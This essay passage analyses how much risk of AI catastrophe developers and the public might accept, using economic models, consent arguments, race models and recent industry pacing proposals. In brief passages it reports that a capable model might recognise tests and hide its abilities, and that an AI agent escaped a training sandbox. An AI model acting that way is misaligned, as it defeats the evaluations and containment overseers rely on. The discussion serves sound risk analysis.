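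This planner is far more cautious than Jones's planner with a γ of 2, despite having a lower risk aversion of 1.5. Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk even though the growth it offers is much slower. The difference arises because this planner's model assumes that life is already almost as good as it can get. Jones chose his constant ū to match how Americans trade money against danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead sets wellbeing to zero at a minimum level of subsistence, and its results fit current consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, a person with a risk aversion of 1.5 already has 99.5% of the wellbeing that infinite wealth could bring.

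The same assumption implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would have to value one more year at $17 million. If we keep the paper's growth rates, discount rate and risk aversion but use Jones's figure for the value of life, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The limit is so low almost entirely because of where the model places the zero point of wellbeing, so it would be a mistake to quote 0.28% as economists' general conclusion about AI.

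The paper makes a better argument for caution elsewhere. People may accept a risk to their own life more readily than humanity should accept the same risk of extinction, because a person who dies can leave children behind. This would justify valuing humanity's survival above the sum of what individuals pay for their own safety, but we can't use it to determine whether the value should be twice that sum or seventy times.

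The paper also shows that someone willing to gamble on AI can be willing to pay an enormous amount for safety. With logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1), the planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if the only alternative were to do without AI, but would also give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10% risk. Both choices make sense because the remaining eighth of an economy that grows by 30% a year soon exceeds the whole of today's economy. By the same reasoning, a developer who says the benefits justify a 20% risk should be eager to spend most of those benefits on reducing it.

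### Counting only people now alive

The 97% break-even risk in Bostrom's simplest model comes from comparing 40 more years of life with 1,400. He defends the comparison by likening superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Refusing the surgery isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within decades if nothing changes.

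The 97% limit depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. If we instead discount future years at 3%, and treat a life expectancy of 40 years as a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, the limit falls to 44%. Bostrom's more elaborate models include such a discount and also allow for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they have. He notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. But the curvature he uses to represent this reluctance, taken from health economics, is only 0.26, far lower than the 2 or 3 that Jones applies to consumption. Adding it to the simplest model, without discounting, lowers the limit only to 93%.

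| Model | Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 30% growth; a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption | 0.28% |
| The same, with Jones's value of life | 30% growth; a year of life worth six years' consumption | 16% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth; life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years | 29% |
| Bostrom | Remaining life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years; no discounting | 97% |
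| The same, discounted at 3% | Remaining life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 44% |

None of these limits means developers should launch at that risk if waiting would lower it. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best policy depends on the initial risk and how fast safety research progresses. If the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. If it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years. The delay is longest when progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress lowers the risk too little to justify waiting. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build the system quickly and then delay its launch for some months or a few years, because researchers learn most when they can test the system itself.

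Bostrom has also said in a comment on the paper that, all things considered, he would not endorse its exclusive focus on existing people. He regards that focus as one component of a more plausible view, or as one party in a "moral parliament". The 97% figure is therefore not his considered opinion, though Häggström worries in *Full speed ahead!* that policymakers will treat it as if it were.

### Where a value gap comes from

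Developers and the public can agree on every probability and still choose differently, for four main reasons. One is that developers collect private gains while everyone shares the loss. Suppose the public counts the gain from AI as 1 and the loss from a catastrophe as 99, and the head of a company agrees but expects profit and fame worth another 10. The highest risk worth accepting is then 1% for the public (1/100) and 10% for the head of the company (11/110). Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence among the reasons some people might want AI sooner than is good for others.

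Higher consumption alone is a weak reason for the very rich to take this gamble, though. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone who consumes 100 times as much as the average American values a year of life at 699 years of consumption. For that person, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 0.07%. A billionaire who accepts a 20% risk must want something else, such as a longer life, a place in history or a better world for other people. In this model, the poor should be the most willing to gamble. Bostrom makes the same point about the old and the sick, who have less to lose and less time to wait. So the public doesn't have a single threshold either, and the people with the most reason to share a bold developer's threshold may have the least influence over the company.

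A second source of disagreement is how much weight people give to those not yet born. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, an earlier estimate by Bostrom, raises the figure to 10 billion. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but considers it unnecessary, since the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act. He also distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because they could imply that no one should cross the street.

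Concern for future people can lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk. When Jones gives the future more weight by cutting the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (which also allows for population growth), the limit for γ = 2 and infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because future people live longer too. Some of that rise comes from population growth. With a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

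This result assumes that society must use AI now or never. If society can wait fifty years for a safer version, nearly all future people will still get the longer lives, and only those who die in the meantime will miss out. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from the point of view of everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. So two people who care equally about future generations may still disagree about how much risk to accept, because one expects a delay to end and the other expects it to become permanent.

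Risk aversion is a third source. The tables show that in Jones's model, raising γ from about 1 to 2 cuts the tolerated risk from 35% to 4.9% without any change in beliefs. But γ doesn't capture one common kind of caution. Jones treats the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's risk is 10% in both cases. He concedes that many people would consider the second far worse. More than 7 billion people would survive the first, while the second might leave nobody alive. Anyone who minds that difference should accept less risk than his model allows.

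*The Economics of p(doom)* adds that a few people will probably decide for everyone. Growiec and Prettner think the public appearances and careers of political leaders and the heads of AI companies suggest that these people are exceptionally unafraid of existential risk. This is only an impression, and it faces the identification problem described earlier, since someone who looks fearless may think the danger is small. But people who found companies tend to be willing to gamble, so it would be surprising if they were as cautious as everyone else.

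Finally, some people don't regard being succeeded by AI as a catastrophe. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Aaronson is less sure. He writes that in a desperate war against a superintelligent "alien", he doesn't yet know whether he would be "on the humans' side or the alien's, or both, or neither". He offers this as an emotional answer, shaped by a lifetime of siding with clever outsiders against bullies. He wants at least to hear the alien's side of the story.

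Even partial sympathy with this view greatly raises the threshold. Suppose someone agrees with the public that the loss is 99 if AI wipes out everything of value, but thinks that in nine out of ten of the outcomes the public dreads, the AIs would be worthy heirs, which would be as good as a success. The average loss is then 0.1 × 99 − 0.9 × 1, or 9, and the threshold is 10% instead of 1%. Someone who thought all such outcomes were good would have no threshold, and would have little interest in better safeguards unless those safeguards also made the successors better.

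The four sources call for different responses. Showing a longtermist that delay would be temporary might help, as might taxing away a founder's private gain. Neither would persuade someone who is happy for AI to replace humanity.

### Staking other people's lives

When Musk said he would board a rocket that might well explode, he was accepting the risk only for himself. The objection to AI developers is that they are risking everyone else's lives too. Häggström asks readers to imagine that they are in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver asks his passengers first, but Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

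We can set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developing ever more powerful AI exposes everyone to a substantial risk of death.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a substantial risk of death without their consent.
3. Developers have not obtained that consent.

Conclusion: It is wrong for developers to carry on.

Developer A, which puts the risk at 0.5%, might deny the first premise. Häggström replies that developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their present tests can't do so. No finite set of tests covers everything a model will encounter in use. A sufficiently capable model might also recognize a test and hide what it can do, so developers can trust the results only if they already know the model won't deceive them. If Häggström is right about the burden of proof, a sincere belief that the risk is low doesn't excuse a developer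 who can't show that it is.

The Manhattan Project set a precedent for going ahead without such proof. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but also called for more research. Nothing went wrong in either case, but a good outcome doesn't show that the decision to go ahead was acceptable, just as a successful jump wouldn't show that the taxi driver was right to attempt it.

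The second premise is harder to defend than the taxi example suggests. In medicine, a patient can stop a treatment by withholding informed consent. If everyone on Earth had the same veto, one person could block any project that affects the whole world, including many that have made people safer and richer. But under any weaker rule, some people face the danger without having agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, therefore thinks such a rule shouldn't be called informed consent.

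Häggström accepts this and asks for democratic consent instead. That would require elections in which AI risk is a central campaign issue and voters understand it well. In *Full speed ahead!* he proposes a solid majority of the world's population as the minimum. No institution exists that could hold such a vote. Even if one did, 60% of people could vote to risk the lives of the other 40% without their consent. Still, majority rule is a familiar way to settle questions on which everyone must live with the same answer, and it would give the decision far more legitimacy than a company's board can.

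A defender of the companies might challenge the third premise by pointing out that more than a billion people use AI and that elected governments allow it. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to a risk of extinction, and extinction would also kill people who have never used a computer. Governments' permission counts for more, though few voters have been able to choose between candidates on this question.

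### The people who die while others wait

Bostrom's surgery analogy suggests another reply, that people also die during a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die in a year, or roughly 0.8% of 8 billion. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

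This assumption strongly favours speed, because even a perfect cure takes time to reach everyone. Even so, on the risk estimates that some developers give, delay would save far more lives than it would lose. If the risk is 20% and an extra year of safety work would cut it to 15%, 62 million people die during the delay, but it saves an expected 400 million. If the risk is only 0.5%, even eliminating it would save fewer lives than a year's delay would lose. The argument about the dying therefore supports Developer A, with its low estimate, much more than Developer B. For people who state high odds, it works only if they think a delay would teach them very little, or that somebody worse would use the time.

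The surgery analogy also leaves the issue of consent unresolved. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however much the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. This operation would have 8 billion patients, some dying and others 20 and in perfect health. Bostrom acknowledges that their interests conflict, and that the old and sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young. But he treats this as a question of how much weight to give each group, and Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent".

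However, the people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either. If the young can veto the operation, some of the old will die of diseases that AI might have cured. One could answer that killing people is worse than letting them die of natural causes, which is why a doctor can't take a healthy person's organs to save five patients. Those who reject that distinction will regard the two groups' complaints as equally strong. In that case, neither course has everyone's consent, which strengthens the case for letting the public decide, because any private decision, including one to stop, overrides someone.

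Whether people have consented to a risk is also a separate question from whether the risk is low enough to accept. If a well-informed world voted to accept a 10% risk, Häggström's complaint about permission would mostly no longer apply, though many people would still think the vote reckless. A company that kept the risk to 0.1% without asking anyone would be much easier to defend on safety than on consent.

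### What the public and regulators accept

Häggström believes that such a vote would go against the developers, because polls suggest that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. But these polls don't show how much risk people would accept. One person may think the risk is 20% and be willing to accept 10%, while another thinks it is 2% and would accept 1%, and both would tell a pollster that they want to slow down. To distinguish between them, a survey has to state the probability of catastrophe and the benefit, then ask whether people would accept that risk for that benefit.

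Häggström guesses that if the average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000, they would most likely ask rudely what the interviewer had been smoking rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He may well be right, but that reply would show only that people find the offer absurd. It wouldn't show that they would refuse it if they believed they could live to 1,000.

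Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people still value their lives highly and so would gain a great deal from extra years, but it also suggests that they are reluctant to risk the time they have. If those patients saw a 1-in-12 chance of immediate death as equivalent to losing one month of the year for certain, they would accept at most that risk, about 8%, in return for excellent health. They might accept a higher risk for extra centuries of life, which were not part of the study.

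Industries that can kill many people at once work to much stricter limits. US and European aviation regulators expect manufacturers to show that any failure that would destroy an aircraft has a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Over sixty years of operation, the risk adds up to about 0.6%, and such an accident might not kill anyone if the containment building holds.

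These limits don't apply directly to AI. A larger benefit can justify a larger risk, and aircraft and power stations offer no prospect of curing ageing. Regulators also choose limits that engineers can meet and check against decades of records, whereas no method can verify that a new AI model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. But even after generous allowances for these differences, the gap in expected deaths is enormous. If a failure at the aviation limit would kill all 300 people on a ten-hour flight, the expected number of deaths per flight is 0.000003. For a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, it is 8,000, and for Aaronson's 2% it is 160 million.

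Aviation and nuclear power also differ from AI in who decides how much risk is acceptable. An aircraft manufacturer may believe faster travel is worth a higher risk of crashes, but it still has to meet the regulator's threshold.

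## Building because rivals will build anyway

A developer can agree with the public about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and still build if it expects a rival to build something more dangerous otherwise. Developer C, a third company in the running example, puts the risk of its own AI at 20% and counts the loss as 99 times the gain. The public agrees with both figures, so it and C have the same acceptance threshold of 1%. With no rivals, C would not build, because building is worth 0.8 − 19.8 = −19 and not building is worth 0.

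But C thinks that if it abstains, a rival will build with probability r = 90%, and that the rival's AI would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe. The rival's AI would have an expected value of 0.7 − 29.7 = −29, so abstaining has an expected value of 0.9 × −29 = −26.1. C builds because building has an expected value of −19, a smaller loss.

| | Total risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| C builds | 20% | −19 |
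| C abstains, and a rival builds with probability 90% | 27% | −26.1 |
| Nobody builds | 0% | 0 |

C's added risk is therefore −7 percentage points. Members of the public who shared its beliefs about the rival would want C to build too, though they would much rather that nobody did.

C stops if r falls below 19/29, or about 66%. With r at 90%, C also stops if it comes to believe that the rival's AI would carry a risk below about 22%. So building is justified only if the rival is more careless than C, though a slight difference is enough.

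Above all, this arithmetic assumes that if C builds, the rival doesn't. If both built and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%, and C would have made matters much worse. The arithmetic also assumes that C's entry doesn't speed up the race. If the pressure to finish first pushed the risk of C's own AI above about 27%, C should stay out. C might also enter and lose to the rival, so it needs at least a 29% chance of winning for its entry to do any good.

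Added risk can also mislead when several companies rely on it at once. Suppose two equally careful developers are both certain to build, each with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and only the first AI built affects the outcome. Each can truthfully claim an added risk of zero, because if it stopped, the other would still build and run the same risk. But if both stopped, there would be no risk.

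### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions AI developers take. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

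Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winner expects s and a loser expects s(1 − e). The cut also has a cost. In the cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, and this costs ε/n. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

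se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster depends on the number of teams (n), their enmity (e) and how much they differ in skill (μ). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity but falls as differences in skill grow, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins.

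Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
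| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak knows it can hardly win without cutting corners. When all teams have full information, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because the second team then no longer gains by undercutting it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's winning AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

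There are exceptions. When μ and e are both low, it can be safer for every team to know everything than to know only its own capability. Adding competitors can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough, because a weak team taking desperate chances is then less likely to win. In that case, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

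The information result also depends on the teams choosing their safety level only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in this model. The two results are compatible because a company that knows a rival's strength can tell how much safety it must give up to win, but companies that have agreed to go slowly also need to see whether the others are keeping their word. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

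People seem to behave somewhat as these models predict. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game can't reproduce the stakes of a real race, but the experiment is evidence against attributing every reckless choice to a taste for risk.

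### The beliefs and values behind the motive

Developer C and the teams in the 2013 model compete for different reasons. C values a safe AI from its rival as highly as one of its own, and it builds only because it thinks the rival's AI would be more dangerous. The teams in the model cut corners because they mind losing, not because they think their rivals are more dangerous. If e were 0 and everyone took full precautions, no team would gain by cutting corners.

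The rivalry motive can therefore include two beliefs, that rivals are coming and that they are less careful, and one value, how bad it would be for a rival to succeed. There is some evidence for both beliefs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of those programmes were probably far from the frontier, and C needs to know about the few rivals that could finish if it dropped out. Its belief that they are less careful is especially suspect, because founders tend to believe this about other companies in general.

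Values matter most when the rival is a hostile state. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Someone could accept that argument and still think Chinese engineers are as careful as American ones.

Such a view can change the decision. Suppose C learned that its rival's AI would carry a 20% risk, the same as its own. Abstaining would then be worth 0.9 × −19, or −17.1, and C would stop. A company that agreed with C on everything else but counted the rival's success as a loss of 2 instead of a gain of 1 would value abstaining at 0.9 × (−1.6 − 19.8), or about −19.3, so it would build. This company agrees with the public on every probability and on how bad a catastrophe would be, but if the public would be content with a safe AI from the rival,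 the public would want the company to stop.

### Would they stop if everyone else did?

Developer C looks just like Developers A and B from outside, but it is the only one of the three that would stop building if all its rivals verifiably stopped. In that case r would be 0, and C prefers 0 to −19. Developers A and B would keep building because they expect gains of 0.5 and 0.2, respectively, even if nobody else builds.

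The answer also shows what kind of game the companies are playing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this picture, which it describes as central to the case for racing. The picture doesn't fit C either. Suppose two companies are like C, and each thinks the other's AI would be more dangerous than its own. Each will build if it is sure the other will build, and stop if it is sure the other will stop. Economists call this an assurance game.

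The distinction affects what an agreement to stop would need. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. Two companies like C would not want to break it, and would mainly need proof that the other had stopped. But a company that also wants the profits of being first could easily be in a prisoner's dilemma, and it has good reason to claim to be like C.

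A developer gives up nothing by saying it would stop if its rivals did, as long as nobody expects them to stop. We learn more by asking what proof it would accept that they had stopped, and what it has given up to make such proof possible.

Stopping is also different from slowing down. As the comparison of fast and careful plans showed, even Developer B prefers the careful one and may go fast only because it fears being overtaken. It would gladly join an agreement to slow down, then keep building at the slower pace. Nearly all the recent proposals from inside the industry are about pace, so supporting them doesn't show that someone is in C's position.

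### Proposals to slow down together

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI labs warn that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

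By the time Mowshowitz wrote, 1,224 people had signed the letter. In an earlier count, signatories made up 9.8% of the workforce at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter.

The signers disagree about stopping. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody in the race will stop alone, so people must coordinate a slowdown if they want to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Both sound like Developer C. But another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed despite being "not in favor of stopping", and promised to fight any pause that risked becoming permanent.

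Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the letter plays down the danger. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20% or over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. The analogy works well against Developer B but doesn't address Developer C's argument, because closing one bridge doesn't cause a less careful builder to open a worse one.

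Amodei set out his own plan in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In the first step, each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Such a concession makes a promise to slow down more believable, because an agreement on pace cannot last if nobody can check it.

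Amodei's rejection of a general pause is harder to reconcile with Developer C. In June he thought the world should at least be willing to try a pause that everyone could verify, but by November he was calling a pause both infeasible and undesirable. C would call it only infeasible. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risk very small, and he seems to want everyone to slow down and then keep building.

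On November 30, Anthropic took two more steps by itself. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He estimates that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. If he is roughly right, these steps are weak evidence of how much of its lead Anthropic would give up for safety.

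Lifland wants something closer to what C would do. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone could not be enough.

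Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they think every frontier lab should make the same commitment. They propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman think shared rules are necessary so that cautious labs don't fall behind. They note that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox.

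Taken literally, Altman and Brockman's commitment never to surrender control is incompatible with C's reasoning. C builds at a 20% risk because the alternative is worse, whereas Altman and Brockman make no exception for cases where a rival would surrender control anyway. But they don't say how large a risk of losing control would count as surrendering it. They also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

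OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also gives reasons to build that don't depend on rivals catching up. It describes continued work on smarter AI as imperative and lists scientific discovery, new businesses and treatments for disease among the benefits. It also counts competition as a good thing, because competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI would presumably not stop just because everyone else did.

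### Whether the race is inevitable

C's decision depends on r, the chance that a rival builds if C does not. This is easy to confuse with the chance that the rival builds while C is racing too. A rival that is racing mainly because C is racing might slow down if C did.

*Against racing to AGI* makes this objection. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing isn't even in a country's own interest. In the example, if C stopped publicly and pressed others to follow, r might fall from 90% to 60%. Abstaining would then be worth 0.6 × −29, or −17.4, and C should stop. If C had instead relied on the 90% estimate, which is based on how rivals behave today, it would have stayed in a race it could have helped to end.

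In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Karpf (2026) makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation shapes which technologies are profitable. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

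These critics are right that forecasting a race can help bring it about, but it doesn't follow that any one company could end it. If C had five rivals, and its stopping cut each one's chance of building from near certainty to 30%, the chance that at least one built would still be 83%, assuming they decided independently. C could therefore still have reason to build.

Anthropic makes much the same point about pausing alone. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. That may well be true of a silent pause. But if the leading company announced that it was pausing because of danger, and offered to extend the pause if others joined, its decision would also be evidence about the danger and might start some of that deliberation.

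### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, becoming the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. When a model reached a specified level of capability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet this condition, whatever its competitors did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer implies this.

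Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives almost exactly the same reason as C. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the first. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

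Competition was not the only reason for the change. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) explains that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for any company acting alone. RAND, a research organization, found in a report that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. That difficulty justifies not promising the safeguard, but Anthropic still has to rely on the argument about rivals to justify continuing to train models that need it.

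The new policy treats added risk and total risk separately. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks its models pose, and it must acknowledge a large risk even if its own contribution is small. If it goes ahead mainly because others would create the danger anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and both its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve. This should make it harder for the company to report an added risk of zero while leaving out a total risk of 20%, although the company makes the estimates itself.

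An appendix comes close to answering the question about stopping. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its serious competitors can make such an argument and it can't. So if everyone else verifiably stopped, Anthropic would have to wait until it had a strong case for safety, which is more than Developers A or B would offer. But Anthropic decides whether the evidence is clear and the argument strong, and the commitment lapses once it believes it has lost its lead. These are the terms of the February version, which the company had revised three times by the end of May.

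Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers regard the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still seem to have thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

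Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the change and ended with a more positive one. They think it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that a model had become dangerous, since noticing might have forced it to pause. But they argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, while a report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also argue that if the real problem is collective action, as Anthropic says, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation than it was.

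The sharpest public attack on Anthropic came on November 18, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

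Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it did so openly, publishing the new policy and a long explanation on the same day. The signers also can't all be objecting to the same thing. They include Soares and the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who became known under the name "Beff Jezos" for urging faster AI development. People who disagree that much about the danger can still all dislike a company they think profits from warning about it.

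Amodei's November essay amounts to a general defence against the charge of racing. He appeals to the Race to the Top, and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. His defence depends on the claim that Anthropic reduces risk on balance.

There is evidence on both sides of that claim. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and the number of other companies with one has since reached 11. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company that races towards superintelligence to set a good example also induces its rivals to race. If even the best current practice is far from adequate, as he believes, spreading it does not make up for the added racing.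 He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second place, though Amodei says this works less well. The claim holds only if the better practices that rivals copied from Anthropic lowered the risk by more than Anthropic's lead raised it by hurrying them, and Amodei estimates neither effect.

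## Beliefs shaped by interest, and the legal line between negligence and recklessness

Developer A builds because it puts the risk at 0.5%, while Developer B builds despite putting it at 20%. These hypothetical developers are easy to tell apart because what they want has no effect on what they believe. Real people's desires can affect their beliefs. Suppose the head of Developer A once thought the risk was 20%, badly wanted to build, and drifted down to 0.5% over several years of hopeful thinking. That person would sincerely believe the new figure, so the company would still have a belief gap with the public, but only because of what its head wanted.

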